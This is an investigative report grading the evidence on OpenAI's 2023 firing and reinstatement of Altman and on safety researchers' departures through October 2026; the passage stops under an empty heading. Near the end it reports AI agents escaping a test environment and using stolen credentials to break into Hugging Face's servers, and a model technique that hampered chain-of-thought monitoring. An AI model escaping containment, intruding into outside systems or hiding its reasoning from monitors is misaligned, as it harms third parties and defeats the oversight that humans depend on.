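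Sutskever's memo had a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the safety board). The section adds little to Murati's account, because its screenshots came from her. In his deposition, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had supported or opposed one. He had thought he knew at the time, but "in hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it". He had thus presented the alleged lie to the directors as established fact, though he knew of it only from Murati.

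Molo's version at the trial was stronger. Piedmont Exedra reports that he asked Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct. But the question was hypothetical, and its assumption that there was no review conflicts with the report that Murati made sure there was one.

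The claim that Altman gave Murati a wrong account of the lawyers' view is *partly supported*. She testified to this under oath, and she had checked with Kwon at the time. The claim that Altman knew the account was wrong is *untested*. A message from Kwon to Altman sent before Altman spoke to Murati would probably settle the question.

### How the firing could be "not about safety"

Lightcap, Shear and WilmerHale all said that safety was not the reason for the firing, but safety procedures came up repeatedly in the trial testimony. Besides GPT-4 Turbo, the board had worried about GPT-4's deployment in India, where Microsoft had offered a version through Bing before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it.

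These statements are compatible if we separate a product's safety from the honesty of the person reporting on it. Suppose a chief executive tells a colleague that the lawyers have waived a safety review when they have not, and the model turns out to be harmless. Nobody has a complaint about the product's safety, but a director who hears the story has reason to wonder whether the chief executive's other statements about reviews were true, and whether the next model will be harmless too. OpenAI's board existed to oversee a technology it thought could become dangerous, and it needed accurate reports to do so.

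Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", although her main example was about a safety board. Sutskever connected management and safety more openly. According to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, he said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI".

WilmerHale's wording excludes concerns about "product safety or security" and the pace of development as reasons for the firing, but not concerns about whether Altman could be believed on these subjects. The company's shorter version, that safety had nothing to do with the firing, is easier to misunderstand, as is the opposite claim that the directors fired Altman for recklessness.

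The theory that the board fired Altman because it thought a product was dangerous or he was moving too fast is *contradicted*. It rested on anonymous reports in the first days after the firing, mostly about Sutskever, and the review and the directors' own testimony give a different reason. The narrower claim, that doubts about Altman's honesty mattered more because they touched on safety, is *partly supported*. Sutskever and McCauley have said something close to it, but nobody has shown how much the connection to safety influenced D'Angelo.

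### Toner's paper and the effort to remove her

In October 2023, Toner and two colleagues published a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot Claude and criticized how OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Altman was angry. Toner says he then "started lying to other board members" to get her removed from the board.

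Sutskever also objected to the paper, testifying that he found it a strange thing for a director to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed Toner's removal with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it. A few weeks later he voted with her to fire Altman.

By McCauley's account, Altman lied to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board. This would have mattered because removing a director, like firing the chief executive, took four votes. Altman had his own vote and, for a time, Sutskever's support. If Brockman had joined them, McCauley's would have been the fourth vote. A director who believed that she had already agreed might have concluded that Toner would be removed and gone along with it.

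This allegation is stronger than most in the memo because McCauley knows first-hand what she wanted. It still depends on the other director's memory of what Altman said, and Altman may have misread a vague comment from McCauley. The claim that he misstated her position is *partly supported*.

Toner says the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about dismissing Altman when the dispute over the paper broke out, so the paper did not start the push to fire him. But it may have made them act sooner. If Altman had found a fourth vote against Toner, the majority that fired him would have lost a member, and he could have looked for a friendlier replacement. No director has testified that fear of losing Toner's vote decided the timing, so that explanation remains untested.

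This testimony also weakens the theory that effective altruists plotted the firing. OpenAI's lawyer pursued that theory in Sutskever's deposition, asking about Toner's past at Open Philanthropy and the marriage between Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to the funder. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, had not spoken to Toner often in 2023, and made the first approach himself. D'Angelo was probably the one who asked for the screenshots. Neither he nor Sutskever had known ties to the movement, so the complaint, and probably the request for evidence, came from people outside it.

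The theory is *contradicted* as an explanation of how the firing began. Toner's and McCauley's background may still have affected how seriously they took a dishonest chief executive at an AI company, but that claim is *untested*, and it would apply to many people who have never heard of effective altruism.

### Sutskever's quarrel with Altman

There is more evidence for the theory that Sutskever acted out of resentment. His memo included his own grievance over Pachocki's promotion. But that promotion came only weeks before the firing, and by Sutskever's account he had wanted to remove Altman for much longer. He may be dating his doubts early to avoid looking petty, but Murati's complaints in 2022 and their long conversations about removing Altman make his account more believable.

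He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had waited because he needed a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that the idea "was not feasible" until several directors left in 2023. This makes the timing look opportunistic, though a director with entirely principled objections would have had to wait for the same votes.

The explanation is *partly supported*. Sutskever had a personal conflict with Altman, and the board had no majority without him. But the conflict over Pachocki cannot have started a process Sutskever had considered for a year, and it gave the three independent directors no reason of their own to vote as they did.

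### Outside interests and the OpenAI Startup Fund

Altman's investments drew much attention at the trial, where documents showed that he held stakes worth billions of dollars in companies that worked with OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* mentions the payments company Stripe, the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion energy company Helion, whose board Altman chaired until recently. Altman replied that he had generally recused himself when there might be a conflict and left the decision to the boards of the companies involved.

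Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about these interests and had sent the board a note listing them before it updated its conflicts policy. Because Taylor joined the board only after Altman's return, his testimony is good evidence of what Altman disclosed to the new directors but almost no evidence of what he had told the previous ones.

The OpenAI Startup Fund bears more directly on the complaint about candour. The fund invests in young AI companies, and for a time Altman controlled it personally as its general partner, the position that runs an investment fund. In her 2024 interview, Toner complained that he had not told the board this while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that Altman told the jury he had never received any money from the fund. He said he had held the position temporarily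 because he was the only executive without shares in OpenAI, and giving it to one with shares would have caused tax problems.

His explanation is plausible and makes the arrangement look less like self-enrichment. But it does not address Toner's complaint that the board had not heard about the arrangement. Altman also confirmed at the trial that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

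The theory that the directors fired Altman because of his outside ventures is *untested*. Toner cited the fund as an example of withheld information, and no director has named the proposed chip company as a reason for the vote. The suspicion about D'Angelo, whose company competed with one of OpenAI's new products, is also *untested*. Altman presented that product on 6 November, but by Toner's account the directors were already discussing his dismissal in October. The presentation therefore cannot have started the discussion, though it could have hardened D'Angelo's view. Sutskever did not remember when he had received the request for screenshots.

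### Altman's answer

Altman told the jury on 12 May that he disagreed with the testimony portraying him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", he said. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." He acknowledged that people he had done business with had called him a liar. OpenAI's lead lawyer told reporters that Musk's team had resorted to "character assassination" because it lacked evidence for its claims.

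Altman said the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to say more. He said he warned them that announcing the firing in a blog post was "a terrible way to execute it", and they replied that it was too late to stop. He described being shocked and angry, and said he now feels "badly for the misunderstandings" with the board. WilmerHale found that the directors gave him no chance to respond before they voted, which supports his complaint about the process.

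"Misunderstandings" is itself a rival explanation, similar to Lightcap's "breakdown in communication". It could account for several of the incidents individually, since a busy executive might garble Kwon's legal advice, McCauley's opinion of Toner or the plans for Pachocki's job. It is less convincing for the whole series, because a person who garbles things at random should sometimes do so to his own disadvantage. In these examples, the error would have got a model released sooner, pushed out a critic or kept two rivals content. But the critics selected the examples, and nobody was collecting cases where Altman passed on an unwelcome message correctly. The explanation is therefore *partly supported*.

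The board's official explanation is *supported* as an account of why the directors acted. WilmerHale confirmed it from documents and interviews, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever have since given much the same reason under oath. The board's claim to have followed a "deliberative review process" is *partly supported*. The directors talked for weeks and asked for evidence, but they did not conduct a full inquiry, and Sutskever did not recall any discussion of interviewing the people his memo named.

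The separate claim that Altman was less than candid with the board is also *partly supported*. Toner and McCauley have given specific examples under oath, some of which do not depend on Murati. Most of Sutskever's examples do depend on her, and Altman disputes the general charge. The jury heard much of this evidence in May 2026 but ruled only that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide which witnesses to believe.

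## Why Altman returned and the board was replaced

The directors' reasons for firing Altman do not explain why he returned five days later. No investor, executive or employee could overrule the board. After Altman and Brockman lost their seats, four directors remained, and three votes made a majority. Even after Sutskever changed sides on 20 November, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have outvoted him, so Altman could return only if they agreed.

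McCauley, Toner and Sutskever gave up their seats, but the old board won concessions in exchange. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an investigation of his conduct. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, less than four months after his removal, with three new directors, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation (Fortune, 2024).

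Observers have attributed Altman's return to the loyalty of his staff, the money they stood to make, Microsoft's offer to hire them, a campaign by his allies, and the board's own mistakes. All five could have contributed.

### The staff letter

On Monday 20 November, employees sent the directors a letter telling them to resign. The signatories threatened to quit and follow Altman and Brockman to a new Microsoft subsidiary if the directors stayed. Hetzner and Ivanova reported that day that more than 500 of OpenAI's 700 employees had signed. A later count was 745 of about 770, or 97%.

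The letter is strong evidence that the staff wanted the directors gone, but weaker evidence of what they thought of Altman. Field (2026) points out in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that the first to sign was Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots for Sutskever's memo. Sutskever signed too, four days after voting to fire Altman. Neither can have signed simply because they trusted his honesty. In the passages Field quotes, the signatories objected to procedure, specifically how the board had removed Altman and Brockman and its decision to replace Murati as interim chief executive after two days.

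The board could also learn less from each new signature as the list grew. The first people to sign took a risk, because the board might have punished them if few others had followed. Someone who signed after 700 colleagues risked almost nothing and may have found it harder to refuse, since only about 25 employees had not signed by the end. Toner later alleged that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Signing was also less risky because nobody would have to carry out the threat if it worked.

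Actual resignations are better evidence. Brockman and three senior researchers quit on the first day, and dozens of employees announced that they were leaving when the board appointed Shear. That made the threat to leave believable, though it does not show that all 745 would have left. The explanation that Altman returned because his staff were loyal to him is *partly supported*.

### The share sale

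Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. At that price, a 0.01% stake was worth $8.6 million. OpenAI was privately held, so its staff had few other chances to sell their shares. The press reported during the crisis that Altman's removal had put the sale at risk, and after his return that it would go ahead.

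The timing fits the theory that employees signed to protect their money, but loyalty would have produced the same signatures. If money was decisive, people with large holdings should have signed earlier than recent hires with few shares. Nobody has published the data to check this, and the final total can't be used to tell the two motives apart because almost everyone signed.

Sutskever had more at stake than nearly anyone. AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026) puts his holding at about $7 billion by the time of the trial. He said in his deposition that, on the Saturday after the firing, he had not worried about losing his shares. Money didn't stop him from voting to remove Altman, though he had not foreseen a revolt that could make the shares worthless.

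The evidence partly supports the money explanation. The sale was real and the firing threatened it, but no message or testimony shows how many people signed because of the sale.

### Microsoft, the investors and Altman's allies

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. Staff who resigned could now leave together and keep their colleagues and their boss, instead of having to look for new jobs separately. The claim that this offer made their threat to resign credible is *supported*, because the staff relied on the offer in their letter.

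Investors led by Microsoft also pushed for Altman's return to OpenAI and for a new board, according to Fortune (2023). Thrive, the buyer in the share sale, was reportedly among them, so it wanted the same outcome as the sellers. Investors also drew up a list of possible directors, which reportedly included Bret Taylor. Taylor helped to commission the WilmerHale review, so his reported place on the list is one more reason to treat that review with caution.

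Text messages shown at the trial suggest that Microsoft was not simply giving orders. Field describes the messages between Murati and Nadella as largely one-sided, with Murati writing most of them. On Monday morning she asked him for a public statement of support, to keep OpenAI from losing researchers to Hassabis or Musk. She also told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board was close to resigning. Scott asked, "For real this time?" She thought so, because Sutskever had signed the letter. After he changed his mind, the other directors still had a majority, but they had lost their only ally among OpenAI's senior researchers.

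Altman's friends ran a campaign of their own. Farrow and Marantz report that he gathered advisers at his San Francisco home, including the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. Lehane encouraged Altman to post on social media, and Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board. Hundreds of employees posted hearts online to show their support.

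Altman was also bargaining. He and Murati exchanged 78 texts in the 14 hours from Sunday evening. He told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept a compromise, and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. Later that night, when Murati wrote that things were "very bad", he said he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". He does not sound determined to win at any cost, though he may have expected her to pass the offer on to the directors.

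The claim that a campaign brought Altman back is partly supported. His allies worked for his return, but nobody knows how many signatures they added, and Murati was already pressing for it from inside the company.

### Murati's part in the reversal

Murati helped bring about the firing and then helped undo it. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati reportedly involved in Sam Altman's firing* (2024) quotes her March 2024 message to staff, in which she said the board had asked her for feedback on Altman. She wrote that she had told the directors only what she had already told him, had never supported their actions, and had "fought the actions aggressively".

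Her later accounts are similar. In testimony reported by Tech Economy, she said she still wanted Altman as chief executive and that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". On 4 June 2026 she told a Bloomberg interviewer that she stood by her feedback to the board and that, if she had not acted as she did, OpenAI would "quite likely" have imploded. According to the transcript, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), she also said that in retrospect she should have paused to ask about the plan for the transition, though no plan existed.

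Toner sees Murati's role differently. She testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Murati then told the directors that she did not want to be interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the firing. In Toner's view, Murati failed to see that her own support would have made it legitimate. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She added that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision.

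The two women agree on most of the facts. Murati criticized Altman to the board, became interim CEO and soon worked for his return. According to her texts with Altman, she rehired him, and D'Angelo knew. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reports that the board replaced her with Shear while she was trying to get Altman back.

Murati and Toner differ over what would have happened if Murati had backed the directors. Murati describes the collapse as a danger she had to respond to, while Toner thinks Murati could have reduced that danger. Employees might well have taken the board more seriously if they had known that their chief technology officer had made similar complaints. But the first resignations came within hours, and other executives were also demanding answers, so Murati probably could not have stopped the revolt alone.

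Murati's claim that she and Sutskever backed Altman's return to keep OpenAI from falling apart is *supported*. Her texts at the time show that she worried researchers would scatter. Sutskever promised that Monday to do everything he could to "reunite the company", and he said at the trial, "I didn't want it to be destroyed." Murati's other claim, that OpenAI would probably have collapsed without her, is *untested* because it depends on how many employees would have carried out their threat to leave.

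### The merger talks with Anthropic

While staff and investors pressed for Altman's return, the directors looked for someone else to run the company. Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly turned them down. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic.

Most of what we know about the merger talks with Anthropic comes from Sutskever's deposition. He placed them on Saturday 18 November, or possibly the Sunday. By his account, Toner told the other directors on a call that there was a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. He said the directors then spoke to both Amodeis and at least one other person from Anthropic, who were excited about the idea but raised practical challenges.

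Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger with Anthropic. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", that none of them opposed it, and that Toner seemed to favour it most. When the deposition became public, Toner replied on social media that this part of his testimony was false. She wrote that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen, and she disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger (quoted by Marketing AI Institute).

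Toner denied starting the merger talks, but Sutskever never said for certain that she had. Some news reports turned his uncertain memory into a claim that she had suggested the merger. The two flatly disagree about the directors' attitudes to the idea. Sutskever was under oath, but he was recalling a brief discussion almost two years later. He had also disliked the idea so much that he may have mistaken willingness to listen for support. Toner had a reason to play the talks down, because people were citing them as proof that effective altruists had plotted to capture OpenAI.

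Toner's reply confirms that there was a call with Anthropic, so the claim that the talks took place is *supported*. Claims about who began the talks and whether any director wanted the merger are *untested*. Notes or messages from either company might settle both questions.

According to Sutskever, the talks lasted only "extremely briefly" and ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, though he did not know what they were. Marketing AI Institute suggests they were the complex agreements that both companies had with their investors, which is plausible but only a guess. Press reports in 2023 said that Amodei had refused to negotiate. Both versions could be true, since Anthropic may have raised the obstacles as a polite way to refuse. Either way, the directors had fired Altman without having a successor who was willing to take the job and stand by their decision.

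### Could OpenAI's destruction serve its mission?

One remark by Toner particularly harmed the board. According to Sutskever's deposition, the executives told the directors at a meeting after the firing that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly than that.

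A serious argument supports her view. The company was only a means to OpenAI's mission, and OpenAI's charter might one day have required it to stop competing anyway. If directors could never accept the company's destruction, they would be protecting a business rather than a mission, and anyone able to threaten to destroy it could control them.

The argument against her is that if OpenAI had been destroyed after Nadella made his offer, Altman and much of the staff would probably have carried on the same work at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders. The nonprofit would have controlled a company with few staff and had no say over what those who had left built. In addition, the directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour, and had not claimed that OpenAI's technology was so dangerous that the world would be better off without the company.

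Sutskever took a position between the two. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. He seems to have been right about that week, though Toner was right about the principle. Her answer also showed the executives that their strongest threat might not work, but gave them no reason to side with the board. Murati texted Altman on Sunday night that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

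### The board's haste and silence

The directors made several mistakes that had little to do with whether Altman deserved to be fired. They gave Microsoft almost no warning, appointed an interim chief executive without securing her support, and had no plan in case she turned against them. Sutskever blamed the rush on the board's inexperience, but he also badly misjudged how the staff would react. Hagey had written that Sutskever expected employees to cheer. Sutskever corrected this under oath, saying he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

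The board also sent confusing signals over the weekend. On Saturday the directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but let a deadline pass. On Sunday night Altman asked Murati why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" if they were so sure he had to go. That day the board announced that it stood firmly by its decision. It repeated that Altman's lack of transparency had kept it from supervising the company, but again gave no example. Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name on the statement.

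The explanation that the board's haste and silence helped Altman return is *supported*. WilmerHale, Sutskever and Murati all found fault with the process, and staff complained about it in their letter at the time. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* likewise says the board failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go.

The board's silence does not explain everyone's behaviour, however. Murati told Altman on Sunday night that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, and she had supplied much of the evidence herself. She still signed the letter, so a fuller explanation might not have won over the rest of the staff.

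### Formal and practical power

The three remaining directors had the formal power to keep Altman out indefinitely. But almost all of the people who trained and ran OpenAI's models had threatened to leave, and the company was worth little without them, so they held most of the practical power. The directors still had to consent to Altman's return, and they used this to keep D'Angelo on the board, keep Altman off it for a time, and get an investigation.

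The board could have improved its position considerably by preparing better. It could have found an interim chief executive who agreed with the decision and would defend it to staff, checked Murati's stories with the people involved, and chosen a few examples that employees would recognize as serious. Speaking to Nadella before the announcement might have delayed his job offer. Waiting until the share sale was complete would have removed one reason for staff to want Altman back, though the proceeds would also have made it easier for them to quit.

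Most of these steps would have meant telling more people or taking more time, so Altman would have been more likely to find out. The directors needed all four votes, so a more careful process might have ended with Altman still in his job and one of his critics off the board.

The directors could not have stopped employees from resigning or Microsoft from hiring them, no matter how well they prepared. They could only have tried to persuade enough employees to stay, and some might have read all the evidence and still preferred to work for Altman.

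## Safety researchers who left or were dismissed by OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave unless Altman came back. He returned, but many of the people who worked on AI's dangers later left. On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and within hours his colleague Jan Leike posted, "I resigned." The two led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. By the end of the week OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups.

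Fortune connected these exits with three earlier ones and asked whether OpenAI's safety staff were "gradually being hollowed out". William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned that year, and OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, reportedly for leaking. In August Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of about 30 people working on AGI safety had left. Fortune (2024) describes AGI safety as work on ways to ensure that a future AGI does not cause a catastrophe. The count alone is weak evidence of motive, because people often leave fast-growing start-ups and nobody has published the departure rate for OpenAI's other researchers.

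### Leike's reasons and OpenAI's reply

Leike explained his departure in a series of posts on 17 May. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that they had reached a "breaking point". He thought OpenAI should put much more effort into preparing for its next models, and said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also accused OpenAI of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products". *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) and many others repeat this line.

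Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The next day he and Brockman published a longer answer, in which they listed what OpenAI had done, such as raising awareness of AGI's risks and preparing for the safe release of GPT-4, and said they would accept delays if a model did not meet their safety standard. They did not answer Leike's complaint about computing power or say whether OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

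Leike joined Anthropic 11 days after his posts. He may already have been talking to Anthropic when he wrote them, which would have given him a reason to criticize OpenAI. But he was also taking a risk, because OpenAI's exit terms at the time could have cost him his shares.

John Schulman, a co-founder who took over the alignment work (research on making AI systems do what people intend), also left for Anthropic, in August 2024. Unlike Leike, he said that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to the field. Both men went to the same rival, so their new jobs cannot explain why only Leike was critical. Schulman may have been more polite, or he may have received more support because Leike had complained so publicly.

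Leike's claim that he left because OpenAI neglected safety is partly supported. Altman accepted some of the criticism, and other people described the shortage of computing power, but no published document shows how OpenAI's leaders weighed the needs of Leike's team against the company's products.

### Sutskever's "big new vision"

Many people assumed that Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman six months earlier, left for the same reason. Nolan also cites an article by Karen Hao in which Sutskever said in 2023 that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI".

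Ilya Sutskever wrote in his farewell post that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and the other leaders, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. In June 2024 he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence. When Musk's lawyer asked him under oath in October 2025 why he had left OpenAI, he said that he had "a big new vision" that "felt more suitable for a new company". He described the company's purpose as "a new and different kind of research".

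Sutskever owned OpenAI shares and ran a competitor when he gave that answer, so he had interests on both sides. The answer fits what he did next, but he may still have disagreed with OpenAI over safety. A researcher with a new idea for making AI safe could give the same answer if he doubted that his employer would pursue it. Sutskever had also lost his board seat and had reportedly not returned to the office after the firing.

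The common belief that he left over safety is *untested*, since he has never said so and the only sworn evidence is for another reason. His own explanation, that he left to start a company, is *partly supported*. He started it within weeks, but he leaves out his damaged relationship with Altman, which probably mattered too.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI. ("Compute" means computing power, mostly from specialized chips.) The promise covered only computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, when its supply of chips was growing quickly, and included no schedule for spreading that amount over the four years. Many people remembered the promise as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing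 power.

On 21 May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about six people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. These people said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and had 200,000 a year later. The promise could then have meant any of these:

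- **A fifth of the original chips for all four years.** The team gets 20,000 chips, which is 20% of the total at first and 10% a year later.
- **A fifth of one year's computing, spread evenly over four years.** The team gets 5,000 chips, or 5% at first and 2.5% a year later.
- **The same amount, mostly at the end.** The team gets perhaps 1 or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

Twenty percent of an original supply is only 10% of the total once the supply has doubled, and the share keeps shrinking as the supply grows. OpenAI could therefore have met the exact terms of its promise while giving the team much less than 20% of its chips.

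Farrow and Marantz published a lower figure in 2026. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told them it got between 1 and 2% of OpenAI's computing power, and one researcher said most of this was on the oldest chips. OpenAI disputes their account. If the figure is right, OpenAI probably broke its promise under the first two readings. Under the third, it could have kept the promise only by making up the difference later, but it dissolved the team after ten months.

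Altman restated the promise in the summer of 2024, writing that, "as we said last July", OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This version is more generous than the original because it drops the fixed base, but it also counts every kind of safety work, which could include stopping today's chatbots from giving harmful answers. OpenAI can fairly point out that in 2023 it promised the computing to a problem, without naming the team as the only recipient. But it has published no breakdown that would let outsiders check either version.

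The claim that the team was short of computing power is *partly supported*. Leike made it under his own name, and OpenAI did not deny it in its reply. However, all the figures come from anonymous people, some of whom may have owned OpenAI shares or signed agreements not to criticize the company. The stronger claim, that OpenAI broke its promise, is *untested*. OpenAI could test it by publishing the team's chip allocations from July 2023 to May 2024.

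### Exit agreements and vested shares

Three days after Sutskever and Leike resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an unusually strict agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For many employees, these shares were worth far more than their salaries.

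Altman answered the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling them. He wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he "did not know this was happening", and that he should have known.

Piper then published some of the documents. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity, and several passages in them gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' shares or stop them from selling. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, had signed a letter that gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release to keep vested shares. Brad Lightcap's signature was on a non-disparagement agreement. In two cases, the departing employee had seven days to decide on a long, complicated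 set of papers.

Altman's signature on the incorporation papers shows that he could have known about the power to cancel shares, but not that he did, because chief executives sign many papers that their lawyers draft and that they barely read. The papers also don't show that he knew how staff were using that power in exit negotiations. Kwon said his team had noticed the problem about a month before it became public, and he took the blame for the delay. Altman's claim of ignorance is untested, though the documents make it harder to believe. An email explaining the provision to him would contradict it.

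On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard papers and released people from existing bans, except where both sides had promised not to criticize each other. The exception could matter to Anthropic's founders, who reportedly exchanged such promises with OpenAI in 2020. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting concerns to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to do so.

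#### What silence does to the evidence

Agreements like these distort the record in one direction, because signatories can praise the company but not criticize it. Suppose 20 researchers leave, ten of them over safety, and the agreement keeps nine of those ten quiet. The public hears one complaint and 19 polite farewells, and may conclude that 5% left over safety when the true share was half. A warm farewell post from before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence of why someone left. Signatories also could not mention the agreement, so outsiders did not know to discount their silence.

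The people who spoke anyway were not typical. Kokotajlo refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. His willingness to give up that much to be free to criticize the company is strong evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show whether he was right about OpenAI or how many quieter colleagues agreed with him.

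OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements in 2024, but this only partly repaired the record. Someone who speaks now after two years of silence is recalling old motives while knowing the outcome. Former employees who still own OpenAI shares lose money if its reputation suffers, while those who have joined a competitor may gain. Sutskever is in both positions. Leike and Schulman work or have worked for Anthropic. Kokotajlo kept his shares after OpenAI changed its policy, so his continued criticism goes against his financial interest.

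### Dismissals over alleged leaks in 2024

OpenAI had fired two researchers a month before Leike resigned. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, citing The Information, names them as Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner, an ally of Sutskever, had worked on the Superalignment team and previously at the FTX Future Fund. Izmailov had spent some time on safety.

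In an interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. He had also given the board a memo criticizing OpenAI's security, and he said the company told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than just warned. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

Both sides agree that he shared a document, but they dispute whether it was confidential and whether OpenAI would have forgiven a less troublesome employee. Neither has published the document or the dismissal papers, so both explanations remain untested. The same two disputes arose again in 2026.

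### Later reorganizations and resignations

In September 2024 OpenAI created a small team to promote its mission, led by Joshua Achiam, who later testified for Altman. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company closed the team in early 2026, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". The article discloses that its writer's boyfriend works at Anthropic. OpenAI had closed two teams with "alignment" in their names within two years, but the staff may have continued similar work in their new groups.

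Safety researchers were also leaving other companies. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Musk's AI company) in about a week that February. One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who published his resignation letter. Resignations at Anthropic, which promotes itself as the safer choice, suggest that some researchers object to the whole industry's direction. A safety researcher's exit from OpenAI therefore doesn't by itself show that OpenAI treats safety worse than its rivals do.

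### The three dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The background was an incident OpenAI had revealed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

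The three also campaigned to keep AI models' reasoning readable. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or other programs can check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made such checks harder. OpenAI treated The Information's report as a possible leak and began looking for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation.

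Free Press Journal adds that security staff summoned the researchers that month and asked to look at their personal phones. The company suspected them of passing details of its models' design to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Some of them had chatted with him on Signal with disappearing messages turned on.

#### OpenAI's account

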